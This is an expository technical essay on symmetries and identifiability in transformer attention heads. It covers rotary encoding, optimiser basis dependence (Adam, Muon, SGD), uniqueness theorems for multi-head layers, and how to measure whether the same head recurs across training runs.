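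If rotary encoding privileges planes, trained models might show signs of it. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) reports that very large values concentrate in particular query and key dimensions of models with rotary encoding, such as Gemma and GPT-NeoX. It found no such concentration in OPT-2.7B or GPT-Neo, which don't use rotary encoding. The large values sit in the slowly turning planes and mostly carry information about meaning, not position. This is plausible because a match on content should count about the same at any distance, which only a slowly turning plane allows.

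These models differ in more than their position encoding, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) makes a closer comparison. It measures the average size of each query and key dimension in models with and without rotary encoding, and the loss after removing dimensions. It proposes that rotary encoding may leave some dimensions of little use for retrieving information from far back in a text.

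The length of a key is still arbitrary, but every permitted change preserves the product of the query's length and the key's length within a plane. So when both lengths are large in the same plane, this reflects the head's function.

### Normalised queries and shared keys

Some newer models normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product, typically by dividing each vector by its root-mean-square size. The overall scales of W_Q and W_K then have no effect on the scores, so each can change independently. Zhao and colleagues list this kind of scaling symmetry for normalisation layers in general. Normalisation reduces the rest of the freedom, however, because an M that stretches some directions more than others changes the lengths by which the model divides, and no later step undoes this. Without rotary encoding, the remaining freedom consists of the rotations and reflections, which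 have 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 dimensions, plus the two scales.

Normalisation layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which restricts the freedom more. The score becomes a weighted sum of the products of matching query and key coordinates. If the 64 weights all differ in size, rotating two coordinates into each other would blend their weights, and no new set of weights could restore the old scores. Apart from changes of scale, the only freedom left is to reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, as with tanh neurons. If the model applies rotary encoding after this step, unequal factors within a plane fix its two axes up to quarter turns. In these models, the premise that a head's coordinates have no privileged basis is false for queries and keys but still holds for values.

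Grouped-query attention restricts the freedom by making several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory. A change of basis for the shared keys then requires the same compensating change in every query matrix of the group, and a change of basis for the values requires the same change in every output matrix. Each group therefore has one M and one N. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that there is no other freedom for small changes without rotary encoding. A layer of 12 query heads in four groups would have 32,768 redundant dimensions, compared with 98,304 if each head had its own key and value matrices.

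With sharing, every query coordinate is still arbitrary, but in the same way for all heads in the group, so one can meaningfully compare those heads' query matrices. Rotary encoding adds another restriction. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains that the same rotation matrices apply to all heads, so each group's M must commute with them and again has 64 parameters.

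### What gradient descent conserves and weight decay removes

A model's architecture determines which heads are equivalent, and training arrives at one of them. Researchers can work out which one using gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Take a head without rotary encoding, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the query-key map W_Q^T W_K. By the chain rule, the two matrices change at the rates

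dW_Q/dt = -W_K G^T and dW_K/dt = -W_Q G

The product W_Q W_Q^T, a 64-by-64 matrix, therefore changes at the rate -W_K G^T W_Q^T - W_Q G W_K^T. Working out the rate for W_K W_K^T gives the same two terms in the opposite order. The difference

C = W_Q W_Q^T - W_K W_K^T

thus stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. The same steps show that W_V W_V^T - W_O^T W_O is constant for values and outputs. In grouped-query attention, one adds up W_Q W_Q^T over the heads in a group before subtracting the shared key term.

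C is symmetric, so it contains 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 separate numbers. The change-of-basis freedom has 4,096 dimensions, and the remaining 2,016 are the rotations. Nguyen and Montúfar show that gradient flow has no conserved quantities for the rotations, although Noether's theorem in physics, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities, might lead one to expect one for each. They also show that the entries of C and its value-output counterpart are the only conserved quantities for attention without rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, the separate scale of each plane still gives one conserved number, the sum of squared query weights in that plane minus the sum of squared key weights.

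Because C is conserved, gradient flow doesn't move freely among equivalent heads. A change of basis that isn't a rotation generally changes C, so the starting weights help determine how the trained head divides its map between queries and keys. The eigenvectors of C are axes of a kind, but they come from the random starting weights, so a new seed gives new ones.

Real training takes finite steps, so conservation is only approximate. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked how the conserved quantities drifted in a language model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. The quantities could stay nearly constant while the model learned, but for some groups of weights conservation got worse over long runs.

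Weight decay removes most of the freedom that C preserves. In its simplest form, an L2 penalty, it adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Suppose a head had a single query weight and a single key weight with product 6. The pairs (6, 1), (3, 2) and (√6, √6) all give the same head, but their sums of squares are 37, 13 and 12. The penalty favours the balanced pair, (√6, √6), because 12 is the minimum.

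The same happens with full matrices. After a change of basis M, the sum of squares is

trace(P W_K W_K^T) + trace(P^-1 W_Q W_Q^T), where P = M^T M

This expression has exactly one minimum in P, where C is zero. All the M that give the same P differ only by a rotation. The penalty therefore reduces the freedom from 4,096 dimensions to the 2,016 dimensions of the rotations, and it can't reduce it further because rotating a matrix doesn't change its sum of squares. Yao and colleagues make a similar observation about linear probes, which are simple classifiers fit to a model's internal vectors. Under gradient flow with an L2 penalty of strength λ, C shrinks in proportion to e^(-2λt), so a long enough run ends up balanced. In a rotary head, balancing removes the 32 scales but leaves the 32 angles.

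Kim's finding that eight public checkpoints needed only mild rescaling is consistent with this account, but it concerns only the overall scale of paired matrices, so it isn't evidence that C is close to zero in those models. Their developers may well have trained them with Adam, whose steps don't conserve C.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

An optimiser is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights and the loss function together rotates the whole training path. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves this for SGD and shows that Adam lacks the property. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second separately for each weight.

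On its first step, Adam in effect keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1), ignoring the overall minus sign. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes roughly (1.4, 2.8), and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1). Rotated back, that step points along (1, 0). Gradient descent would follow (3, 1) in both cases.

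Renumbering coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam's path, because Adam applies the same rule to each coordinate. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared these changes with general rotations of the internal basis of a fitted matrix, which are similar to rotations of a head's query and key axes. Over the first 40 steps, renumbering and sign flips changed Adam's path by no more than rounding error. With general rotations, the largest discrepancy was 91% of the size of the parameters, and the matrix that Adam finally fitted changed by about a third of its size. For gradient descent, the effects of both kinds of basis change stayed within rounding error.

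The best-known evidence that this matters in transformers comes from the residual stream. Tim Dettmers reported that a few stream coordinates in large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This was puzzling because a large feature should spread over many coordinates in a stream without a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier dimensions out of 1,280.

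Their main measure was kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a normal distribution, so a kurtosis far above 3 indicates that the axes are special. The kurtosis of the model's stream was far above 3 but dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

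Elhage and colleagues then eliminated the other suspects:

- They replaced layer normalisation with a version that works identically in any rotated basis. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.
- They rotated the weights of a trained model to test whether limited numerical precision favoured the original axes. The loss barely moved.
- They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These performed as well as the original, and kurtosis in the stream fell to about 3. But when every layer used the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the basis where the layers did their computing.

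That left Adam as the strongest remaining explanation for the dependence on the axes, though they called this conclusion provisional. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, made the missing comparison by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. The SGD model reached the same loss after about 16 times as many steps, so a lack of training can't explain the missing outliers. They call the result conclusive. The evidence is strong for this model, but they tested only one small architecture on one narrow dataset.

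Neither experiment included measurements inside the heads. Adam also updates W_Q and W_K coordinate by coordinate, so the mechanism is present there, but I expect a weaker effect. When Elhage and colleagues gave every layer its own rotation, only small tails remained, which suggests that the outliers depend on many layers sharing the same axes. A head's query axes are used only by that head or its group. The absence of concentrated large values in OPT and GPT-Neo also suggests a weaker effect if those models were trained with Adam, as they probably were.

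### Other optimisers

Adam is still dominant, but some newer optimisers treat a weight matrix as a whole. Muon takes a running sum of gradient matrices and roughly equalises its singular values, the amounts by which it stretches different directions. Rotating the rows or columns of the gradient rotates Muon's step in the same way, so Muon itself favours no particular axes within a head. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically pair it with Adam for embeddings and biases. In a Muon-trained model, Adam's updates to the embeddings can therefore still give the residual stream some preference for particular axes, and its updates to any query, key or value biases can do the same in the heads.

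The evidence that Muon reduces outliers is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models optimised with Muon and with Adam for eight benchmarks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and nearly equal on the other two. The differences were small, much smaller than the gap Caples and Neuhaus found between Adam and SGD.

Shampoo and SOAP also adapt their steps without relying on the stored axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes SOAP as Adam in a rotated basis derived from Shampoo's gradient statistics. Rotating the problem rotates that basis with it. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that methods of this kind can be equivariant to rotations of the input data if they adapt the input side of the first layer. For a head's query axes, the relevant side is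 the output side of W_Q.

Designers can also break the symmetry on purpose. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, add query and value biases that the model doesn't learn, which give each head a preferred direction. In models with 124 million parameters, this narrowed and sometimes closed the gap between simple optimisers and adaptive ones that use more memory. It also let individual heads amplify meaningful classes of token along that direction. Coordinates in such a head can carry meaning because the added biases provide a reference direction that a standard head lacks.

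### What a new seed can and cannot preserve

The argument that every rotated version of a trained head is equally likely holds only if rotations preserve both the head's function and the distribution of its starting weights, and the optimiser is rotation-equivariant. Starting weights drawn uniformly from an interval don't meet the condition on the distribution, because it is shaped like a cube, which most rotations change, although renumbering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not. The table assumes normally distributed starting weights and a head without rotary encoding or normalised queries and keys.

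| Training method | Changes of axes it respects | Premise it violates |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum or an L2 penalty | All rotations | None |
| Adam and AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) | Renumbering and sign flips | Rotation-equivariant optimiser |
| Muon for matrices, Adam for biases | All rotations, if the head has no biases | Rotation-equivariant optimiser, but only through the biases |
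| Shampoo and SOAP in their exact form, on both sides of each matrix | All rotations | None |

Adam's violation only partly weakens the argument. Renumbering a head's 64 query and key dimensions gives an equally probable set of starting weights, and Adam preserves the renumbering throughout training. So even if Adam makes heads line up with their axes, there is no reason to expect the 17th axis to have the same function in two runs. With Adam, a dimension from one run might still have a counterpart under a different number in another run, as a neuron might, but there is no reason to expect this under SGD.

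Rotary encoding fixes some of the numbering, because coordinates 17 and 18 always belong to the plane with the ninth frequency. With Adam, the changes compatible with both the architecture and the optimiser are quarter turns within each plane. Two quarter turns flip the signs of both coordinates. So for any pair of independently seeded runs, there is an equally likely pair in which the correlation between their 17th query coordinates has the same size but the opposite sign. Averaged over seeds, that correlation is therefore zero.

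## Why the whole head remains identifiable

The changes of basis described so far each act inside a single head, and it isn't obvious why they couldn't also mix different heads. GPT-2 small joins the averaged values of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers before the output matrix. An invertible 768-by-768 matrix could mix these numbers across heads as well as within them. If the neighbouring weights could absorb any such mixture, the boundary between two heads would be as arbitrary as the axes inside one, and asking whether a particular head recurs would make no more sense than asking whether the 17th query coordinate does.

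### Mixing two heads leaves a remainder

*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) lists head mixing as an approximate invariance of a transformer, on the grounds that the output matrix can absorb it. The invariance is exact when the mixing stays within each head, because it then only changes the basis of that head's values. Mixing across heads generally breaks the invariance, because each head averages its values with its own attention pattern before the output matrix is applied.

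Take two heads with one value dimension each, and fix a destination position. One head has attention weights a_j, values v_j and an output vector o. The other has weights b_j, values u_j and an output vector p. Together they write

o Σ_j a_j v_j + p Σ_j b_j u_j

Now replace v_j by v_j + u_j, and try to compensate by replacing p with p - o. If the two heads had the same attention pattern, the changes would cancel. In general, the new total differs from the old one by

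o Σ_j (a_j - b_j) u_j

If one head attends to the previous token and the other to the first token of the text, this remainder is the difference between u at those two positions, written along o, so the heads are distinguishable by their attention patterns.

### The theorems

That example excludes only one kind of mixture. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* excludes the rest by proving that heads with different query-key maps are independent, meaning that they can't cancel one another. Suppose a layer has heads with query-key maps A_1, …, A_h (which here include the factor of 1/8 in the scores), no two of them equal, and value-output maps B_1, …, B_h. If the heads' outputs add up to zero on every input of every length, then every B_i is zero.

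To compare two layers that compute the same function, one subtracts one from the other. The difference is a sum of heads that is zero on every input, so each head in one layer needs a partner in the other with the same W_QK and the same W_OV. The paper turns this into a full description of a layer's symmetries under three conditions:

- The head dimension is no larger than the stream.
- Every product W_QK and W_OV has the highest rank that its factors allow, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.
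- No two heads in the same layer have the same W_QK.

Two such layers with the same number of heads compute the same function if and only if renumbering the heads and changing bases inside them can turn one layer into the other. Twelve heads can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, but reordering them leaves each head intact.

Random starting weights practically always satisfy these conditions, but training could still bring a layer close to violating them.

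### Why distinct softmax patterns cannot cancel

The proof needs only a simple input made up of one vector x and n copies of another vector y. It uses the heads' output at the position of x.

1. Head i divides its attention between x and the copies of y. The total weight on y is p_i = n / (n + e^(s_i)), where s_i = x^T A_i (x - y). The head therefore writes B_i x + p_i B_i (y - x).
2. When y equals x, only the terms B_i x remain. They must add up to zero for every x, so they drop out of the general case too. What is left is the condition that the terms p_i B_i (y - x) add up to zero.
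3. Because the A_i all differ, one can choose x and y so that the s_i all differ. Moving y along the straight line through x multiplies every s_i by the same number t. Each p_i then follows an S-shaped curve in t, and s_i sets its steepness.
4. Curves of different steepness are linearly independent if n can vary as well. No fixed combination of them stays at zero, so each B_i (y - x) must be zero separately. This holds for a whole region of possible differences y - x, which is only possible if B_i is zero.

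Suppose two heads have s = 1 and s = 2, with one copy of y. Their weights on y are 0.269 and 0.119 at t = 1, and 0.119 and 0.018 at t = 2. For the second head to cancel the first head's contribution, B_2 (y - x) would have to be -2.3 times B_1 (y - x) at t = 1 and -6.6 times at t = 2, which is impossible because the matrices are fixed.

The input must also vary in length because, as the paper notes, independence can fail at one fixed length. For example, suppose two heads have the same value-output map B and opposite query-key maps, A and -A. On a text of two tokens, x and y, their weights on each token sum to one, so together they write B(x + y) whatever A is. Another such pair with the same B and a different A would therefore give the same output on every two-token text, but not on every three-token text.

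The theorem covers layers without a mask, in which every position attends to the whole text. It also holds for GPT-2's heads, which cannot attend to later positions, because if x comes last, it can attend to every copy of y and the calculation is the same.

Agreeing on every list of real-valued vectors is a stricter requirement for two layers than agreeing on all text. Zhao and colleagues distinguish weight changes that preserve a network's output on all data from changes that preserve it only on some, and a language model's heads receive only vectors that some text produces. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the mean. Once one folds the learned rescaling and bias into the head's matrices, no input to the head has a component along the all-ones direction, so how W_QK would treat such a component has no effect. Two layers can therefore agree on all text and still differ on vectors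 that no text produces.

### Shared keys, rotary encoding and depth

Nguyen and Montúfar show that grouped-query attention doesn't weaken the boundaries between heads that share keys and values. The independence theorem involves only the products, so two equivalent grouped layers must agree on every head's W_QK and W_OV. The only effect of sharing is that the heads of a group must change basis together. The result is local, covering only weights close enough to the originals that no head could turn into another, which excludes renumbering.

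*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes grouped attention as identified per group, not per head. This refers to the coordinates, since each head in a group still has its own pair of products. The paper's title makes the broader claim that using multiple heads helps identify the parameters, and the number of possible basis changes supports this. A single head with 768 query and key dimensions would allow 589,824 independent changes to its query-key basis, while twelve heads of 64 dimensions allow 49,152 in total. Dividing attention into heads removes eleven twelfths of the freedom because a change of basis can't mix dimensions from different heads.

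For rotary encoding, Tran and colleagues prove, rather than assume, that two layers computing the same function have equally many heads when all the heads have the same dimension. For example, a 12-head layer can't compute the same function as an 8-head layer with heads of that dimension.

All of this concerns one layer at a time. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) conjectured that the function computed by a deep stack of softmax attention layers almost always determines both the combined value map of all the layers and each layer's scores as a function of the stack's input. The function does not determine each layer's own maps, because the next layer can undo a change of basis in the vectors it receives. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves the conjecture for stacks with one unmasked head per layer. In exceptional cases, an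 early layer collapses and makes later scores unobservable. For example, if it gave every position the same vector, any attention pattern in the next layer would produce the same average.

Each block of GPT-2 combines many attention heads with an MLP. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* leaves the full symmetry group of even one such block to future work. Identifying the heads from the whole model's outputs would require what Nguyen and Montúfar call compositional identifiability, which means that the function of the whole network determines the function of each part. Stacks of linear layers lack this property. None of these results settles whether two complete GPT-2 models with identical outputs must have identical heads.

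### Where the boundary between heads becomes weak

The theorem's conditions either hold or fail, but trained heads can satisfy them by a wide or narrow margin. If two heads have exactly the same W_QK, they always have the same attention pattern, and their combined output depends only on the sum of their value-output maps. The pair is then equivalent to a single head whose W_OV can have rank 128. Any invertible 128-by-128 matrix can mix the two heads' values, so there are infinitely many ways to divide that map between them, and the pair's value freedom rises from 8,192 dimensions to 16,384. In models with biases, heads that differ only in their key bias also have the same pattern, because the key bias has no effect on the softmax.

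Two heads are unlikely to have exactly equal attention weights, but nearly equal weights have almost the same effect. If the weights in the two-head mixture above differ by a total of 0.02, adding all of one head's values to the other's would change the output by at most 2% of the largest value times o. The value-output maps would look completely different, but the layer would behave almost as before. Two previous-token heads in the same layer could easily have attention weights this close.

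Heads that nearly always attend to the first token pose a similar problem. If every text begins with the same marker, the first position's stream vector x_1 is the same in every text, because later tokens can't influence it. Such a head therefore adds the constant vector W_OV x_1 at every position, which the output bias could do instead. If a layer has several of these heads, ordinary text mostly determines only the sum of their constant vectors. Their query-key maps may be quite different, but the difference shows only on the rare inputs where they attend to other tokens.

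If W_OV is zero, the head writes nothing and W_QK can be anything, which is why the rank condition excludes such a head. If W_OV is merely tiny, the theorem applies, but replacing W_QK entirely would hardly change the layer's output. The training signal for the queries and keys also passes through W_OV, so the head may keep much of its random initial W_QK, and there would then be little reason to expect it to look the same in another run.

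Konda calculates how much the output's sensitivity to the query and key weights can fall when all of those weights in a stack are close to zero. If they are all scaled by a small factor ε, then with softmax the sensitivity falls in proportion to ε in the first layer, ε^5 in the second and ε^17 in the third. This happens because nearly uniform attention makes all positions alike, so later layers have almost nothing to distinguish. The effect should be considerably weaker in GPT-2, where the residual stream keeps positions distinct. Still, the result shows that weights can be identifiable in principle but too weak in their effect on the output to measure.

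### What happens without softmax

Some efficient models drop the softmax and use the raw scores as weights. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* studies this kind of attention and shows that even a single head is then less well defined, because doubling W_QK and halving W_OV leaves the output unchanged. With softmax, doubling the scores would sharpen the attention pattern.

With several heads the loss can be much greater. Suppose two heads share one key dimension and one value dimension, as in grouped-query attention. At some destination, their queries are 1 and 2, and the two source positions have keys 1 and 0 and values 1 and 0. One head writes along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). We can mix the heads by adding the second head's query to the first, which makes the queries 3 and 2, and subtracting the first head's output vector from the second, which makes the second vector (-1, 1).

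| Version | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No softmax, original | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| No softmax, mixed | (3, 0) | (-2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Softmax, original | (0.73, 0) | (0, 0.88) | (0.73, 0.88) |
| Softmax, mixed | (0.95, 0) | (-0.88, 0.88) | (0.07, 0.88) |

Without softmax, the totals agree for every input. Any invertible 2-by-2 matrix could mix these heads without changing the totals, so ablating "head 1" would remove whatever the chosen mixture assigned to it. With softmax, mixing the heads changes the result, because the weight for a query of 3 is not the sum of the weights for queries of 1 and 2.

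When heads have separate keys and values, their limited rank rules out many such mixtures. But without the softmax, a further distinction disappears even inside one head. In the simplest case, where the query, key and value each have one dimension, the head multiplies the key at each source by the value there and adds up the products, so swapping the key and value vectors doesn't change the result. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (2026) describes such a head by a symmetrised product of the two vectors. The separate roles of W_QK and W_OV therefore depend on the softmax too.

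### From identifiable to recurrent

The case for treating heads as candidates for recurrence has four premises:

1. The individual coordinates inside a head are arbitrary, apart from exceptions such as rotary planes.
2. A head's two products are not arbitrary, because every permitted change of basis preserves them. François and Ravera go further and propose reformulating attention and its training in terms of such invariants.
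3. Under the conditions above, a layer's function determines which pairs of products it contains, and leaves only their numbering open.
4. Something can reappear in a second model only if it is well defined in the first.

A whole head could therefore reappear, whereas it makes little sense to ask whether an arbitrary coordinate does. MLP neurons are candidates on the same grounds, because they cannot be mixed with one another either. So are quantities calculated from the products, such as singular values.

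The argument also doesn't show that heads recur across training runs. The theorem compares two layers that compute the same function, and two training runs do not end with the same function. The runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared had similar accuracy, which is far weaker than computing the same function. Two models could each have a definite set of heads but share none of them, just as every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes but neighbouring numbers need not have similar factors. For example, 1,000,000 is 2^6 × 5^6, while 1,000,001 is 101 × 9,901.

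The theorem doesn't establish that layers with nearly the same function have nearly the same heads, and the pair of heads with almost equal patterns is a counterexample to that claim. An approximate version may well hold for heads with clearly different patterns and substantial outputs. It would still apply to two runs only if they developed layers with similar functions, and models with similar predictions may divide the computation among their layers differently.

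Inferring recurrence from identifiability also requires assuming that similar data and a similar training objective favour similar heads. This is plausible because the same text contains the same regularities in every run, and a head that exploits a common one lowers the loss whatever the seed. A reasonable objection is that a model with 144 heads may have many ways to reach the same loss, and three heads could share a job in one run that a single head does in the next.

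The theorems cannot show which of these possibilities occurs, because they don't refer to data, loss or optimiser. In small experiments, *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* trained a head with a two-dimensional input to imitate a target function, starting from the same weights with and without softmax. Over 30 runs, the key and value vectors typically became closer to parallel in both cases, quickly without softmax and more slowly with it. Softmax changes which heads are identifiable, but this drift does not follow from identifiability alone.

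The premise therefore needs a direct test, in which researchers train models with the same architecture, data and objective but different seeds, and look for the same heads in each. Because these models compute different functions, their products will not match exactly, so the researchers must first decide how close a match is enough.

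## What counts as the same head in two models

Any claim that a head recurs requires a measure of similarity and an estimate of how similar two unrelated heads would look by that measure. Comparing W_QK and W_OV entry by entry fails across models, even though both products are well defined within each model.

### Numbering, stream axes and model size

Head numbering is the easiest obstacle to handle. The numbers are arbitrary, so matching a head to one in another model requires comparing it with every candidate there and choosing one.

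A change of basis inside a head cancels in W_QK, but a change of basis in the residual stream does not, because W_QK takes stream vectors as its inputs and each model has its own axes for those vectors. If a rotation O turns every stream vector x of a model into Ox, and the weights change to compensate, the head's maps become O W_QK O^T and O W_OV O^T. The attention scores stay the same because the rotations in the map cancel those in its inputs, but the entries of the matrices change.

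A two-coordinate head can have a W_QK with a 3 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Renumbering the two residual stream coordinates moves the 3 to the bottom left. The head does the same thing as before, but no position is nonzero in both the old and new matrices. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0, since it is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the matrices' lengths.

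In GPT-2 small, the average cosine similarity between a head's W_QK and a randomly rotated copy of itself is

(tr W_QK)^2 / (768 ‖W_QK‖^2)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖W_QK‖^2 is the sum of all the squared entries. For a matrix of rank 64, the squared trace is at most 64 times the sum of squares, so the average is at most 64/768, or about 0.08. A head can look unrelated to itself.

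There is no reason to expect models trained from different seeds to number their residual stream coordinates the same way, because the argument about renumbering a head's query dimensions under Adam also applies to these coordinates. Comparing the models' weights entry by entry would therefore fail even if training never rotated anything.

The weight matrices of heads cannot be compared entry by entry when two models differ in width. Differences in depth also make it unclear where to look for a head's counterpart. The counterpart of a head in layer 5 of a 12-layer model might be in layer 5 or layer 10 of a 24-layer model, or its function might be spread over several layers.

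### Quantities that survive the change of model

An attention pattern has one row and one column per token, whatever the width of the model, and rotating the residual stream doesn't affect it. If two models split text into the same tokens, all their heads therefore have patterns of the same shape, which is why Bali and colleagues compare heads by their patterns. But a pattern doesn't show what W_OV does. One head might copy the identity of the preceding token while another writes only whether that token was a comma, and their patterns could be identical. Patterns also depend on the chosen text, so two heads that behave alike on news articles may behave differently on source code.

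The weights themselves become comparable once we express them in terms of tokens. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column of stream coordinates per vocabulary entry, and W_U the matrix that turns the final stream vector into a score for each entry. Elhage and colleagues form two tables:

- W_E^T W_QK W_E shows how strongly each token, as a destination, favours each token as a source.
- W_U W_OV W_E shows how much attending to each token raises the score of each possible next token.

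Rotating the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix O turns the embedding matrix W_E into O W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U into W_U O^T, so O cancels in both of a head's token-by-token tables. In both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, each table has 50,257 rows and columns, or about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64.

These tables describe a head that reads token embeddings directly. A head in a later layer reads a stream to which earlier layers have already added, and the tables can miss its main input altogether. An induction head is a case in point, because its keys depend on what an earlier head wrote. A GPT-2 head that attends to the preceding token may do so by matching position vectors, which the token table also omits. (A similar table with position vectors in place of embeddings would show this.)

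Heads can be compared by their eigenvalues and singular values without a vocabulary or a text, because O W O^T has the same eigenvalues and singular values as W for any orthogonal matrix O. Heads in GPT-2 small and medium both have 64 dimensions, so each map has at most 64 nonzero singular values and the lists can be compared entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues of the table W_U W_OV W_E as a sign of copying, because a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own scores.

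A list of eigenvalues doesn't show which directions they belong to, so a head that copies names and a head that copies numbers could have the same list. Agreement can also be weak evidence that two heads are the same. The singular values of large random matrices vary little from one draw to the next, so the heads of two untrained models already have nearly the same singular values.

Researchers can design inputs that test heads for one behaviour at a time. For example, they can feed a model the same string of random tokens twice in a row and measure how strongly each head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Random tokens rule out grammar and meaning as explanations, and researchers can run the same test on any two models. But such tests find only behaviours that somebody thought to look for, and a head can pass one while mostly doing something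 else in ordinary text.

Unlike the other measurements, ablation shows how much the rest of the model relies on a head, so its result describes the model as much as the head. Bali and colleagues mention backup circuits, which come into play only when the main one fails. If a head has a backup in one run but not in another, removing it could be harmless in the first and harmful in the second, although the head computes the same thing in both. Conversely, two heads that each raise the loss by 0.01 when removed could do entirely different things. Comparing the increase in loss token by token would be more informative than comparing the totals.

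### How similar two unlike heads look

Even a cosine similarity of 0.7 between two attention patterns on a short text is very weak evidence that the heads are the same. Attention weights are never negative, so the similarity can't fall below 0. Heads also can't differ much in the early rows, and their first rows are always identical because the first token can attend only to itself.

We can calculate a baseline from two unrelated heads. One spreads its attention evenly, so row i has weight 1/i in each of its first i positions. The other is a perfect previous-token head, with weight 1 on the preceding token in every row except the first, where the token attends to itself. For a text of n tokens, we flatten each pattern into a vector.

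1. In each row, the previous-token head selects a single entry of the uniform head, which is 1/i. The dot product is therefore H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.
2. Row i of the uniform head contributes i × 1/i^2 = 1/i to its squared length, which is also H_n.
3. The squared length of the previous-token pattern is n, because each row contains a single 1.
4. The cosine similarity is H_n / √(H_n × n) = √(H_n / n).

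The table gives this value for several lengths. It also compares the previous-token head with a head that always attends to the first token. Their attention patterns agree only in the first two rows, so their similarity is 2/n.

| Tokens in the text | Uniform and previous-token | First-token and previous-token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
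| 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

A uniform head has this same similarity to any head that puts all its weight on one token in each row, regardless of which tokens that head selects. Leaving out the first row, where all heads agree, helps only a little, lowering the value for four tokens from 0.72 to 0.60.

Bali and colleagues found that similarity between runs drops sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attributed to greater variability in how tokens interact. Over the same range, the baseline for these two dissimilar heads falls from 0.68 to 0.30, so arithmetic may explain part of the drop.

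Longer texts don't help with heads that send most of their attention to the first token. Suppose two heads both give it a weight of 0.9 and each put the remaining 0.1 on a different token. In each row beyond the first few, their dot product is 0.81 and both squared lengths are 0.82, so their similarity is 0.99. Yet the 0.1 on which they differ may account for everything the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

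### Choosing a partner

The simplest way to pair heads is best-match, which compares each head in one run with every candidate in another and keeps the highest similarity. Bali and colleagues compare attention patterns. They average the similarity over a set of prompts, take the maximum, and then average the maxima over all the other runs. Their candidates normally come from the same layer.

Taking the maximum similarity over many candidate heads inflates the score. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The best of 12 unrelated candidates will then score about 0.66 on average, and the best of 144 about 0.76. Averaging over many runs doesn't remove this bias, because every value in the average is inflated. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, similarity rose slightly, which they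 attributed to the larger pool of candidates.

Choosing a head's partner on one set of texts and measuring their similarity on another removes the inflation that comes from chance features of the texts. Some inflation remains, because among 144 unrelated heads some will be more similar to a given head than others on any text. To control for this, the partner can be compared with the head's best match among the other heads in its own layer of its own model. If the supposed counterpart in another run is no more similar than this neighbour, the search has found a common type of pattern, and possibly nothing more specific.

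Best-match can also pair several heads in one model with the same head in the other. For example, if a layer in run A has two previous-token heads, and the corresponding layer in run B has one previous-token head and one head that does something else, both heads in A could be matched to the single previous-token head in B.

| | Previous-token head in B | Other head in B |
|---|---|---|
| First previous-token head in A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
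| Second previous-token head in A | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Suppose best-match pairs both heads in model A with the same head in model B, at an average similarity of 0.95. One-to-one matching uses each head only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity (or the lowest total distance). Here, that pairs one head in A with a head in B at a similarity of only 0.30, so the average falls to 0.625. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying every possibility, and its number of steps grows with the cube of the number of heads. One-to-one matching still selects the most favourable of many pairings, so it also inflates similarity, though less than best-match does.

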